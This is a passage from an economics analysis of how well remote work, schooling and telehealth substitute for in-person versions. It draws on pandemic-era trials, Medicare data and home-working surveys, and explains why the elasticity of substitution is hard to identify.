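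All three trials compared online tutoring with no extra tutoring, so they show that a remote tutor is better than none, but not whether a remote tutor is as good as one in person. Goldhaber and colleagues cite a review of pre-pandemic research in which frequent tutoring in small groups raised maths scores by 0.38. The studies differ in the children's ages, the tutors' training and the number of hours, and any of these could account for the gap between 0.38 and the 0.26 for online tutoring. The two figures therefore don't show that online tutoring delivers about two thirds of the benefit.

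Online tutoring may work better than online classes because a tutor can see at once when a child is lost or has stopped listening. The Texas children also had adults around them at school, so only the tutor was remote. The cadets in online classes, by contrast, complained mostly of losing concentration and feeling cut off from their instructor.

### Have the children caught up?

By spring 2022 the average American pupil in grades 3 to 8 had fallen half a grade behind in maths and a third of a grade behind in reading, according to the *Education Scorecard* (2026) of Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research, which puts state test results on a common scale. An early estimate suggested that pupils made up about a third of the maths loss and a quarter of the reading loss within a year. Maths scores have continued to recover, but later data show that reading scores fell until 2024, with the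 first signs of a turnaround in 2025 (Harvard Graduate School of Education's *New Education Scorecard Finds “U-Shaped Recovery”*, 2026).

Recovery has still been slow. Only Louisiana has returned to its 2019 level in both subjects (Turner, 2026, *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID*). Pupils in the poorest schools lost 0.7 of a grade in maths between 2019 and 2022 and have regained only a fraction of it (Donald, 2026, *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds*). The Scorecard researchers credit federal aid for most of the progress in the poorest districts, which would otherwise have stayed at their 2022 level on average. Absence also remains high, with 23% of pupils chronically absent in 2024–25, against 15% before the pandemic.

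On a separate national test, younger children seem to be doing better. The average score of nine-year-olds rose by 4 points in both reading and maths between 2022 and 2025, which brought reading back to about its 2020 level but left maths 4 points short (NAEP's *Scores for 9-year-olds improved in reading and mathematics in 2025*). Most of these children were four when schools closed, however, so their scores are little evidence of whether children who had remote lessons have caught up. The thirteen-year-olds tested in 2025 were eight or nine at the time of the closures. Their average scores in both subjects had not risen significantly since 2023 and were still below the 2020 level.

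Not all of the shortfall is due to the pandemic. US scores began to fall around 2013, and reading scores fell as fast per year from 2017 to 2019 as from 2019 to 2022. Comparing reading scores in 2019 and 2022 would therefore make a decline that had already begun look like an effect of remote schooling. Comparing remote with in-person schools is safer because the earlier decline affected both, and Goldhaber's predictions also account for the slow progress of 2017 to 2019.

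Scores elsewhere have kept falling since schools reopened. *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports results from the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. Between 2022 and 2025, the average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 14 points in reading and 9 in maths. The report equates a year of schooling with about 20 points but warns against applying that figure mechanically. Reading scores fell by 20 points among advantaged students and only 4 among disadvantaged ones, the reverse of the pattern that remote schooling produced in America. Something other than online lessons must be behind much of this decline. PISA is less useful for measuring recovery in America because too few US schools gave complete responses for the OECD to rule out bias in the country's results, according to Chalkbeat's *U.S. moves up in PISA test score rankings* (2026).

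### Why a test-score gap does not give σ

Like the productivity gap between home and office workers, the learning gap between remote and in-person pupils measures relative quality, not σ. Two services can differ greatly in quality and still be close substitutes. For example, a slow printer is a close substitute for one twice as fast if two slow ones can do the same job.

Schools do offer something that the trials of home working lacked, which is a third mix. Hybrid pupils split their time, so in principle their scores show how days at home and days in class combine. Let q be the learning from a fully remote year as a share of the learning from a fully in-person one. If hybrid pupils spend half their days in each place and learning follows the CES formula, then:

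learning in a hybrid year = ½(1 + q^ρ)^(1/ρ), as a share of an in-person year

Goldhaber's conversions to school years imply that 0.1 standard deviations is roughly a tenth of a school year's learning in maths. The figures below apply that conversion to the extra losses.

| School | Learning in a remote year | Learning in a hybrid year | Implied σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-poverty | 80% | 97% | About 10 |
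| Middle | 71% | 92% | About 11 |
| High-poverty | 64% | 85% | About 20 |

These high values of σ are very fragile. The margin of error on the hybrid estimate for low-poverty schools is enough by itself to move σ from about 7 to over 20. In Jack's study, hybrid teaching avoided almost exactly half of the maths loss, which would make σ close to infinite. Districts also used "hybrid" to describe many different timetables, which were not randomly assigned.

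Even a precise estimate of how much students learned online would cover only test scores. Families also want childcare and a place for their children to make friends, and in 2020 they wanted to avoid infection. A parent may therefore refuse online school at any discount, even if it teaches 80% as much maths. The pandemic produced no price data on such choices, because public schools were free whether online or in person, and districts decided which to offer.

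Universities come closer to a market where substitution can be measured, because students there pay and choose. In 2021–22, 54% of American college students took at least one class online, up from 28% a decade earlier, despite the evidence that they learn less that way. Research that Kofoed and colleagues cite shows that colleges cut tuition as they put more courses online, and that online competitors draw students away from traditional colleges. To estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, a researcher would need to see how enrolment responded to a change in relative tuition that had nothing to do with quality. If online tuition fell by 10% relative to campus tuition and the ratio of online to campus students rose by 20%, σ would be about 2, whatever the gap in grades.

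Part of that response might not be substitution. Online students tend to be older, have jobs and live further from campus, and many would never have enrolled in person. As with the Swedish health apps, a researcher who counted them all as switching from the classroom would overestimate σ.

The quality gap is more useful for estimating α, the remote share of work. That share depends partly on whether teachers count as able to work from home, and Dingel and Neiman classify nearly all of them that way. A remote year that teaches 64 to 80% as much maths as an in-person one may be acceptable in an emergency, but few parents would accept it in ordinary times. For a forecast of AI in a normal economy, it makes more sense to count lesson planning, marking and some tutoring as remote tasks and to leave out most classroom teaching of children.

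## What did people go back to once they could choose?

American schools went back to classroom teaching almost completely, while offices and clinics only partly returned to in-person work and care. Americans still do about a quarter of their paid working days at home, up from 7% in 2019, and about 6% of Medicare outpatient visits are remote, up from almost none. These figures should be better evidence than anything from spring 2020, because the risk of infection no longer forces people to stay remote. But employers, insurers and lawmakers, as well as workers and patients, decide how much remote work and care there is.

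### Where each service settled

The home-working figures in the table come from a monthly online survey. The latest figure is from *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The peak figure is from FRED's *Work from Home Rate* (2026), as quoted by Zacks, an investment research firm.

The data on Medicare visits come from *Telehealth and Outpatient Utilization*, an early version of the study by Lee and colleagues. *Temporal Trends and Sociodemographic Differences in Telemedicine Utilization, 2019–2024* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 46 million visits at Penn Medicine, a health system around Philadelphia. *Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits Has Stabilized* (Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues, 2026) counts 411 million primary care visits in records from Epic's software. Health Capital Topics' *Telehealth Utilization Stabilizes as Legislative Uncertainty Persists*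 gives Epic's figure for mental health. The *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, counts patients instead of visits.

| Service | Remote share of | Before | Peak | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid work | Full working days | 7% (2019) | 62% (May 2020) | 26% (July 2026) |
| Medicare outpatient care | Visits | 0.1% (2019) | 41% (April 2020) | 5.7–7.0% (2023–24) |
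| Penn Medicine outpatient care | Visits | 0.7% (2019) | 17% (April 2020) | 4.0% (2024) |
| Primary care, Epic records | Visits | – | Over 8% (July 2022, start of series) | Just under 6% (October 2025) |
| Mental health care, Epic records | Visits | – | – | Over 26% (October 2025) |
| Medicare | Patients with a remote service that year | – | 48% (2020) | 23% (2025) |
| College | Students with at least one online class | 28% (about 2011) | – | 54% (2021–22) |

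In the two Medicare rows, the share of patients is much higher than the share of visits because many patients have one remote appointment a year and several in person. Telehealth's share of spending is lower still. The American Medical Association puts it at about 3% of Medicare's spending on physician services from early 2022 to March 2025, down from 15.6% in April 2020.

One national survey seems to contradict the table. Kim, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023*, found that remote visits rose from 1.8% of all visits in 2020 to 4.5% in 2021 and 4.8% in 2023, with no fall after the lockdowns. They point out that annual figures hide the peak in April 2020. But Penn Medicine's full-year share for 2020 was 9.8%, so annual averaging can't explain a figure as low as 1.8%. The survey relies on people's memories and probably missed many early phone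 and video calls. Its 2023 figure is close to the others.

Visit counts also leave out online messages, the kind of remote care that has grown most. According to NYU Langone Health's summary of a study of Epic health records published in June 2026, patients sent their clinicians an average of 5.4 messages a year in late 2025, up from 2.2 in early 2020. In-person visits have returned to between two and three per patient per year, and the researchers conclude that digital care is supplementing them.

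### How much home working is there really?

Estimates of the home-working share differ by more than the share has changed since 2023. In *Measuring Work from Home*, Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025) found that headline estimates from leading US surveys ranged from about 15% to 35% or more. Some surveys count people, while others count days or hours. When they counted paid days for similar groups of workers, the range for 2024 narrowed to 18–28%, with their own online survey near the top.

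In *How Many People Work From Home?*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) thinks the true share is about 20%, the figure from the American Time Use Survey. Its interviewers phone people and ask them to account for a whole day. People who fill in online surveys probably do more of their work online than others of the same age and education. The online survey also implies that about 20% of work in restaurants and hotels happens at home, which is hard to believe for jobs such as cooking and cleaning.

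Decker's other argument is weaker. He estimates that people could regularly do only 25% of jobs from home, and says there can't be more remote workers than remote jobs. But a job doesn't have to be fully remote for someone to do it from home one day a week, and 26% of full-time employees split their week between home and the workplace, compared with 12% who are fully remote. BLS's *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* also puts the share of people with the option well above 25%.

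The size of the change depends on the survey. The 7% for 2019 comes from the time-use survey, so comparing it with an online figure mixes two methods. AEI, a Washington think tank, makes a similar objection to charts that join a census series on commuting to the online survey. When the time-use survey is used for both dates, home working has nearly tripled rather than quadrupled. The 62% peak is also doubtful, since the government's survey for May 2020 found only 35% of employed people working from home because of the virus.

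The online survey is still useful for the trend because its method has changed little since late 2021. Its home share was 28% in mid-2023, about 25% in April 2026 according to WFH Research (2026), the same team's website, and 26% in July. Between 2023 and 2026, it fell from 34.8% to 30.8% among people with a four-year degree, but only from 20.1% to 19.1% among those with no more than a high school education. So home working has not quite settled, at least for graduates.

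### Why the resting points differ

The need for physical contact explains most of the difference between medical specialties. From 2021 to 2024 Medicare paid for remote care on similar terms across specialties, yet patients used it far more in psychiatry than in eye care or orthopaedics. In a 2024 survey cited by Health Capital Topics, 68% of psychiatrists said they conducted more than a fifth of their weekly visits remotely, compared with 32% of neurologists, 4% of dermatologists and 2% of ophthalmologists.

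The result for dermatologists is surprising, because a patient can hold a rash up to a camera. Perhaps many patients need a closer look or a skin sample. This example suggests that a task's description is an unreliable guide to how well it will move online.

Doctors also use video more with patients they know. At Penn Medicine, 7.3% of return visits were remote, compared with 4.7% of first visits. Patients who lived at least 15 miles from the Penn clinic had 6.0% of their visits remotely, compared with 4.6% for those within 5 miles. Nationally, though, people in metropolitan areas use remote primary care about twice as much as people in rural areas, who have the longest journeys but often a poor internet connection.

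Payment rules explain more of the change over time. KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026) reports that before March 2020, Medicare mostly covered telehealth only for rural patients, who usually had to travel to an approved clinic to take the call. The 0.1% share in 2019 therefore reflects the law much more than what patients wanted. Today Medicare pays a doctor as much for a video visit to a patient's home as for an office visit. But for most care, Congress extends this coverage only for limited periods, and it lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025. Clinics have little reason to reorganize around coverage that may expire. Medicare's coverage of remote mental health care at home is permanent, which may have encouraged therapists to give up their offices.

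Licensing limits remote medicine but not most remote office work. A doctor generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is during the call, although some states have agreements that make this easier. A programmer in Ohio can work for a Californian company without a licence from either state.

Who chooses between remote and in-person services also differs. School districts made the decision for their schools, and most parents wanted the classroom back. Decker writes that nobody teaches school over Zoom now, a slight exaggeration because some full-time virtual schools exist. College students choose and pay for their own classes, and online classes have become common. In medicine the patient, the doctor and the insurer all have to agree, so any one of them can prevent a remote visit.

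### Return-to-office mandates

Employers ultimately decide where their employees work, and many have been requiring more time in the office. The law firm Sheppard, Mullin, Richter & Hampton will require all its US lawyers and staff to come in four days a week from 2027 (ABA Journal, *Sheppard mandates 4-day-per-week return to office*, 2026). More than 1,000 employees of the British bank Barclays signed a union-backed letter against a new three-day office rule (Randall, *Barclays faces staff revolt over tightened return-to-office rules*, 2026).

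*Remote And Hybrid Work Aren't Going Anywhere, New Census Data Suggests* (Hill, 2026) reports that remote and hybrid work has held at about 22% of US employment despite return-to-office mandates. One reason may be weak enforcement. *Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a survey of more than 150,000 American firms, 70% do not monitor whether staff meet on-site requirements. Mandates may partly explain the four-point fall among graduates since 2023, but so could a weaker job market in the industries that allow the most home working. None of these figures isolates the effect of a mandate.

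Return-to-office mandates may not bring back much in-person work, even when staff comply. In *Remote Work from the Office*, Emanuel and Harrington (2026) surveyed college-educated Americans and found that on roughly half of their office days, they spend the whole day on Zoom calls or working alone. The main reason is that their teammates are in other offices or at home.

*The Big Shift in Working Arrangements* (Steven Davis, 2025) gives the example of a team of five who each start working at home one day a week, on different days. (This Davis helps run the online survey and is not the Davis of the commuting study.) The home share rises from 0 to 20%, but the whole team is never in the same room again. Davis estimates that 40% of American work meetings now have at least one remote participant. The home share therefore understates how much work people now do at a distance from one another,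 and a return to the office would not reverse all of it.

Workers who have tried working from home would like to do it about half a day more each week than they do now. Employers also offer fewer fully remote jobs, and more fully on-site jobs, than employees want. The share of work done from home has settled at a compromise between employers and workers, and it would probably be higher if workers alone decided.

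### Did home work improve, or did people find they liked it?

Home working was possible before 2020, so something must have changed for it to last. Davis, Ghent and Gregory, who estimated σ from commuting, think that home working became more productive because everyone adopted it at once. Steven Davis gives the example of a law firm, which could have tried home working in 2019, but not with the courts, its clients and rival firms at home as well.

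Most American workers surveyed in 2020 and 2021 said they got more done at home than they had expected, and the employers of those who were most pleasantly surprised planned more work-from-home days after the pandemic. These are self-reports, and people who like working from home may overestimate how much they get done there.

Home working can also last because people find it works better than they expected, and still lower output. In Steven Davis's simplest model, everyone starts by believing that home work is 10% less productive, and workers would accept a 5% pay cut to do it. Nobody works at home, because the loss is larger than the pay cut. Then the pandemic forces everyone to try it, and half of them learn that the loss is only 2%. That half keeps working at home, and productivity across the economy ends up 1% lower than before the pandemic.

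A change in tastes would cause the share of people working from home to settle at the same level. Suppose working from home really does lower productivity by 10%, but half of the workers find they like being at home enough to give up 12% of their pay. Half would again stay at home, and overall productivity would fall by 5%. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to look at pay. Home workers should earn 2% to 5% less than they would at the office if home work improved, and 10% to 12% less if tastes changed.

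*Why Remote Work Stuck* (Valdes-Bobes and Lukianova, 2025) applies a richer version of this test to US survey data from before and after the pandemic. In its model, workers differ in skill, jobs differ in how well they suit remote work, and each worker and employer jointly agree on pay and remote hours. The paper infers tastes from how much arrangements vary between similar workers and how pay changes with hours worked at home. It infers technology from which workers end up in which occupations and how much more occupations suited to remote work pay.

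They estimated the model separately for 2019 and 2024, and then changed one part at a time:

| What changes after 2019 | Remote share of work | Part of the actual rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6.8% | – |
| Technology only | 9.5% | 30% |
| Preferences only | 12.1% | 58% |
| Everything | 15.9% | 100% |

Changes in the mix of workers account for most of the remainder. Valdes-Bobes and Lukianova also find that the productivity of remote work rose by 46%, and they treat this as confirming the technology account because the 2021 draft by Davis and colleagues had the same figure. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two models imply very different responses to the same gain and so can't both be right about how people choose. A 46% gain was enough to triple graduates' home days in the 2021 draft, but it raises the remote share by only 40% in Valdes-Bobes and Lukianova's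 model.

The split between tastes and technology depends on some weak data. The survey had no question on telework before 2022, so Valdes-Bobes and Lukianova had to predict each worker's remote hours in 2019 from another survey. Their source for 2024 also gives one of the lowest estimates of home working, so they explain a rise of 9 percentage points, compared with about 20 in the online survey.

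A deeper problem is that the model probably counts some changes in employers' behaviour as changes in workers' tastes. Many employers did not allow home working before the pandemic. The model assumes that workers and employers freely agree on hours, so a worker whose employer banned home working looks like someone who didn't much want to do it. When the ban ends, her preferences appear to have changed.

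Direct questions about pay give only modest support to the idea that tastes changed a lot. Buckman and colleagues cite an experiment published in 2017, in which call-centre applicants would accept 8% less pay to work at home, and a survey from early in the pandemic, in which Americans valued two or three home days a week at 8% of pay. The two groups are different, but the average value placed on working from home hadn't obviously changed. This may still fit the model, in which the average taste for flexibility rose by only 12% while the spread between workers rose by 30%. Tech workers, who would reportedly give up 25% of their pay, may be at the far end of that spread.

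One problem with the productivity account is that few employers endorse it. In the survey of 150,000 firms, only 2% said home work was more productive, and 7% said on-site work was. Graduates also work at home most in English-speaking countries and least in Asia, although much the same software is sold in both, which suggests that better tools are not enough.

Preferences probably mattered more, though the 58% figure is too precise. The two causes also reinforce each other. When clients and colleagues stay at home because they like it, video calls become the normal way to meet them, and a worker at home gets more done.

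### What a resting share reveals

A stable remote share is good evidence that the remote version of a service is workable. Millions of people who have tried both versions now choose some remote work or remote care, and their employers and insurers tolerate it. But we can't infer the elasticity of substitution (σ) from the share alone, because the share also depends on how good the remote version is, how much people like it and what it costs them.

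The rise in home working from 7% to 26% shows the difficulty. The table shows how much more productive home work must have become relative to office work to produce that rise, using the formula from the commuting study and assuming commutes and rents did not change.

| σ between home and office days | If productivity explains the whole rise | If productivity explains 30% of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
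| 2 | +367% | +93% |
| 3.56 | +83% | +29% |
| 5 | +47% | +18% |
| 10 | +19% | +8% |

Every cell is consistent with a home share of 26%. The share alone can't rule out the first row of the middle column, which looks absurd because of a judgement about productivity. Office mandates add another unknown, since a firm that moves from three office days to four cuts its home share from 40% to 20% even if its staff can do just as much at home as before.

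Medicare looks more promising, because its coverage rules changed what patients pay. Suppose, as before, that a remote visit costs $100 without coverage and $20 with it. The remote share rose from 0.1% to about 6% after Medicare began to cover visits at home, which implies a σ of about 2.6. The 2025 lapse in coverage, at the same prices, implies a σ of only about 0.2. By then, clinics had bought the equipment, patients had learned to use it, and doctors expected Congress to restore coverage.

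## Which confounders distort the estimates, and in which direction?

The start and end of Medicare's coverage imply very different values of σ at the same prices, so the gap must come from other things that changed. Estimating σ requires the relative price of remote and in-person service to change while their relative productivity and people's tastes stay the same. The pandemic did nearly the reverse. Closures took away in-person service, the risk of infection made what remained less attractive, and remote tools improved quickly. These and several other changes push estimates of the mode elasticity both up and down, by amounts nobody has measured well. Most of them push estimates of the task elasticity up.

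### What changed in 2020

A patient whose clinic has closed will book a video call whether it is nearly as good as a visit or much worse, so her choice shows only that she prefers a video call to no doctor at all. Infection risk, by contrast, lowers the value of going in even where in-person visits are allowed, so it acts like a change in tastes or productivity.

The two drafts by Davis, Ghent and Gregory on home working show that whether a researcher can infer σ from the pandemic depends on how they describe the shock. The 2021 draft treats the pandemic as a 50% fall in productivity at the office. If graduates start with 10% of their days at home, and rents and commutes stay the same, its formula gives a home share of 31% for a σ of 3, 64% for a σ of 5 and 88% for a σ of 7. A researcher who accepted this description could infer σ from the home share. The 2023 draft instead limits everyone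 to 40% of their earlier office days. Office days then fall by 60% whatever σ is, so the fall can't be used to estimate σ. The real pandemic combined both kinds of shock.

The response also depends on how good remote tools already were. The 2021 draft includes a hypothetical pandemic in 1990, when home work is assumed to be a third as productive as in 2019, and almost nobody moves home. With a σ of 5 and a 50% shock in both years, the formula raises the home share from about 0.1% to 2% in 1990 and from 10% to 64% in 2020.

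Infection risk can also bias estimates of the task elasticity, σ, upward. In April 2020 the number of in-person jobs had fallen by about 14% relative to jobs that can be done from home. If this had been only a fall in the supply of in-person work, its relative pay should have risen by about 37% at a σ of 0.5 and by under 2% at a σ of 10. A researcher who saw little change in relative pay would therefore conclude that σ is high. But many of those jobs disappeared because customers stopped eating in restaurants, which would have held down relative pay at any σ.

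### The impossibility theorem

Economists who study capital and labour have struggled with this problem for decades. The standard reference, *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, 1978), proves that data over time on output, inputs and marginal products are not enough to determine σ, the elasticity of substitution, because a different σ combined with biased technical change could have produced the same data. Technical change is biased when it raises the productivity of one input more than that of the other, as better video software does for remote work.

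Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare this with estimating a demand curve. If the price of wheat and the amount sold both change, either supply or demand may have shifted, and those two changes alone can't show which. To estimate the demand curve, the researcher needs something that shifted supply but not demand, such as bad weather.

The CES formula makes the difficulty easy to see. Give each kind of work its own productivity, A_R for remote work and A_N for in-person work, and let w_R and w_N be the two wages. Then:

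ln(w_R/w_N) = [(σ−1)/σ] × ln(A_R/A_N) − (1/σ) × ln(R/N)

Each year of data supplies two equations, this one for relative wages and another for total output. But each year also brings two new unknowns, that year's A_R and A_N. However many years the researcher collects, there is always one more unknown than there are equations, and the extra one is σ. She can pick almost any σ and then find productivities that fit the data perfectly. (The exception is σ = 1, where productivity drops out of the wage equation.)

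Collecting more data of the same kind therefore doesn't help. A regression only hides the difficulty. Rearranged for total pay, the same relationship is:

ln(remote pay / in-person pay) = (1−σ) × ln(w_R/w_N) + (σ−1) × ln(A_R/A_N)

Nobody observes the last term, relative productivity, so it ends up in the regression's error. If tools improve at the same time as relative wages change, the wage coefficient picks up some of the effect of the tools. An instrumental variable would solve this, but it has to shift relative wages without being related to relative productivity.

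### What researchers assume instead

Most researchers add an assumption about technical change, and their estimates depend largely on it. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) gives examples from research on capital and labour in the US. Berndt assumed that technical change favoured neither input and got a σ of 1. Later studies allowed for a bias and got 0.5 to 0.9. Karabarbounis and Neiman compared countries instead and estimated 1.25. According to Grossman and Oberfield, Glover and Short later used similar methods with different data choices and got slightly less than 1. Economists have worked on this question for half a century, with much better data than the pandemic's, and still disagree about whether σ is above or below 1.

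Researchers can't use the data to test an assumption about the bias unless they already know σ, as Grossman and Oberfield point out. Barnett's σ of 12.9 depends on such an assumption, because he held productivity and the weights on the two kinds of work constant when he fitted it to US data.

Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) are more hopeful. In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, they tested which methods could recover a known σ from artificial data. Estimating the production function jointly with the input demand equations worked better than estimating a single equation, and under some conditions it recovered σ reliably. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method adds assumptions about how technology changes. Oberfield and Raval cite the same paper as evidence that σ is hard to recover even with such assumptions.

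The usual assumption that relative productivity grows steadily over time is especially bad for 2020. Davis and colleagues report that the share of days US graduates worked fully at home rose from 4.0% in 2003 to 8.5% in 2019, and they assume that this share then quadrupled within about three years. If a researcher lets relative productivity grow only at its old pace, the regression attributes most of the jump to changes in relative costs and overestimates σ.

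### One rise in home working, many values of σ

Suppose the share of days that graduates work at home rises from 10% to 30%, as the 2021 draft assumes. The ratio of home days to office days goes from 0.111 to 0.429, so it grows 3.86 times. If rents and commutes don't change and productivity explains the whole rise, the productivity of home work relative to office work must have been multiplied by:

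3.86^(1/(σ−1))

| σ between home and office days | Change in relative productivity of home work |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −93% |
| 3 | +96% |
| 5 | +40% |
| 7 | +25% |

Every row fits the rise in home days exactly. At a σ of 0.5, people spend more days at home because home work has become far less productive and they need more of it to go with their office work. That explanation is absurd for 2020, but we can tell only from what else we know about home working. The rows for 3, 5 and 7 are much harder to tell apart. Choosing between them requires knowing how much home productivity rose between 2019 and the new normal, and the trials of home working don't measure that change because they compare home and office at one time.

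Davis and colleagues get a 46% gain at a σ of 5, slightly more than the 40% in the table, because rents change in their full model. Office rents fall by about 15% and home rents rise, which draws people back to the office, so home work has to improve more to keep them at home.

A change in tastes could also explain the rise in home working without any gain in productivity. In the 2023 draft, Davis and colleagues test this by assuming that home work was already as productive in 2019 as it was afterwards. Their model can then explain why so few people worked from home in 2019 only if workers disliked employers who allowed it. That conflicts with experiments in which job applicants accept lower pay for the option. But if employers banned home working, as in Valdes-Bobes and Lukianova's model, the ban would look like dislike among their staff.

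Their other test uses office prices. They argue that if home work had been this productive all along, demand for offices would stay near its pandemic level and rents would fall by about half. Share prices of property companies implied that office buildings lost less than 5% of their value between January 2020 and December 2021, much closer to the 8% fall their own model predicts. This is weak evidence against a change in tastes, because a modest change could have settled the share of work done at home at about a quarter, which wouldn't halve rents. Many pre-pandemic leases also still had years to run in 2021.

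### What made remote work look too good

Most arguments from 2020 are that remote work must be a good replacement for in-person work because in-person work fell sharply while output or quality fell much less. Anything else that held up output or quality leads to an overestimate of σ.

The easiest tasks moved first. If the share of value lost by going remote rose evenly from zero for the easiest task to 100% for the hardest, the easiest third of tasks would lose 17% on average, the middle third 50% and the hardest third 83%. In 2020 researchers mostly saw the easiest third. Sorting also happens within a task, as when Swedish nurses sent simpler cases online and an ordinary comparison of online and in-person patients missed most of the extra emergency visits. Sorting raises estimates of the mode elasticity, and of the task elasticity too when someone treats the success of the tasks that moved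 as evidence about the tasks that stayed.

Official statistics also missed some of the loss in quality. National accounts value public schooling largely by what it costs, so a teacher on full pay adds the same amount to measured output however much pupils learn. If schooling is a twentieth of output and remote pupils learn a quarter less, the hidden loss is 1.25% of output. Adding that to the 9.2% fall in US output lowers the implied mode elasticity from a little under 5 to about 4. Counting quality losses in doctors' visits, court hearings and university courses would lower it further. Output also leaves out some benefits of remote services, such as saving patients a journey, but these seem unlikely to have been as large as the losses in 2020.

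Stimulus spending also supported output, and accounting for it lowers the implied mode elasticity to about 3. The estimated boost of 4.7% is about nine times the difference in output between a task elasticity (σ) of 0.5 and one of 10, which is half a percentage point. A small error in measuring the boost could therefore produce almost any σ.

Many people also started working from home at the same time. In Davis and colleagues' 2023 model, this makes home work more productive, but only while the others stay home. Learning to work from home adds a lasting gain. Davis and colleagues can't measure the split. Their preferred value makes the temporary part about 9% of the rise in graduates' home productivity, but the model allows up to two thirds. A researcher who mistakes this gain for a response to costs will overestimate the mode elasticity. The effect on the task elasticity is unclear, because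 on-site staff lost contact with the colleagues who had gone home.

Finally, people who began working from home kept the relationships and skills they had built in person. A team that had shared an office for years could rely on what its members already knew about each other, and a site manager could supervise by phone a crew she had trained in person. This advantage shrinks as staff leave. Suppose a firm loses a quarter of its staff each year, veterans do equally well at home, and newcomers trained at home produce 18% less, like the new data-entry workers in Chennai. Output per worker would then be down by about 1% after three months but 10% after three years. The 18% may be too high for people with a quiet room, and newcomers may catch up eventually. Still, a study that ended in the summer of 2020 would have missed most of any such loss, which biases estimates of both elasticities upward.

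### What made remote work look too bad

Hardly anybody had time to prepare to work from home in 2020. Both drafts by Davis and colleagues account for the space people work in, and the 2023 draft adds equipment. Using the 2023 draft's values, someone who works four times as many hours at home without getting more space produces 22% less there than if the space had grown with the hours. If her equipment doesn't grow either, the loss is 37%. People have since bought desks and moved to larger homes, so the 2020 figures understate what home work can do. This lowers estimates of the mode elasticity, and also of the task elasticity because remote jobs contributed less than they normally would.

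Stress and illness reduced output and learning in person as well as online, so comparing a remote class in 2021 with an ordinary class in 2019 attributes the whole loss to remote teaching. In well-off American schools that stayed remote all year, that comparison nearly doubles the apparent loss in maths, from 0.20 to 0.37 standard deviations. Studies that compare remote with in-person provision in the same months avoid most of this bias. For output as a whole there is no unaffected group to compare with, so illness makes the fall look more like a failure of substitution, whichever elasticity is being estimated.

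The short horizon also lowers estimates, because people replace one input with another more easily when they have time to build, retrain and move. In the 2023 model, the same rise in productivity puts graduates' home share at 38% while housing supply is fixed, and at 43% once builders can add space. Grossman and Oberfield have the same concern about estimates for capital and labour that rely on brief movements in prices. But the difference may be small, since a study they cite by Chirinko and Mallick used only slow movements and still found a σ of about 0.4.

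The long run also gives customers time to switch firms. Oberfield and Raval estimate that σ between capital and labour was about 0.5 within the average American factory in 1987, but 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole, because factories that used more of the cheaper input also won customers. A study that follows the same firms through a few months of lockdown leaves out this switching, which accounts for about a third of the manufacturing-wide figure.

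### Workers who left

Job losses can bias estimates of the mode elasticity in either direction. If a researcher attributes the whole fall in output to people working from home, she includes the lost output of waiters and shop assistants who were not working at all, so her estimate is too low. If she uses output per hour instead, her estimate is too high, because the loss of so many jobs with low output per hour raised the average.

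The estimated task elasticity, σ, comes out too high. Counting jobs by type gave a fall in output of about 15% at any σ, compared with the actual 9%, so raising σ cannot close the gap. If the in-person jobs that disappeared paid half the in-person average, however, the formula gives a fall of 9.4% whether σ is 0.5 or 10. The loss of low-paid jobs may therefore explain why output fell so little, whatever the value of σ.

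The table gathers the likely directions. "Up" means that ignoring the confounder makes the estimate of σ too high.

| Confounder | Mode elasticity | Task elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closures and infection risk | Up | Up |
| Easiest tasks moved first | Up | Up |
| Unmeasured loss of quality | Up | Up |
| Stimulus | Up | Up |
| Everyone moved at once | Up | Unclear |
| Stored-up relationships and skills | Up | Up |
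| Emergency set-up | Down | Down |
| Stress and illness | Down | Down |
| Short horizon | Down | Down |
| Workers leaving the labour force | Unclear | Up |

The confounders differ so much in size that counting how many push in each direction doesn't give the net bias. For the mode elasticity, the direction probably depends on the service. The emergency set-up may have been the main thing holding back an experienced programmer with a spare room, while the national accounts probably made a ten-year-old's remote lessons look better than they were. For the task elasticity, the upward biases look larger to me, especially the selection of easy tasks and the low pay in the jobs that disappeared.

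### Which research designs come closest?

Random assignment is the best way to find out whether a remote service is worse than an in-person one, but it doesn't give σ, because it compares two modes at fixed mixes and involves no price. A price change is more useful than random assignment for estimating σ, provided the price changed for reasons unrelated to the service. The table ranks the available designs by how close each comes to estimating the mode elasticity.

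| Design | Example | What it identifies | What is missing for σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in a fee or in coverage | Swedish fee for online doctors from age 20 | How use responds to price | The value of patients' time and trouble |
| Random assignment | Ctrip, Chennai, West Point | Relative productivity or quality | A price change, or several different mixes |
| Quasi-random assignment | Swedish nurses, Stanford cardiologists | The same, for borderline cases only | As for random assignment |
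| Staggered adoption | Israeli doctors, US school districts | The effect of more remote access on use or learning | A known change in cost |
| Aggregate series | Barnett's fit to US output | σ only if the assumed path of productivity is right | An independent measure of productivity |

The choice of study design can matter more than the data. Ellegård and a co-author had earlier used difference-in-differences to compare users of online doctors with non-users in Skåne, in southern Sweden, and found no sign that online consultations replaced clinic visits. When Ellegård and colleagues used the fee instead, in two other regions, they found that 45% of online consultations did. They think the earlier method failed because, as in the Californian study, the comparison group hadn't fallen ill. Surveys that ask patients what they would have done otherwise give even higher figures, perhaps because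 people like to justify having called a doctor.

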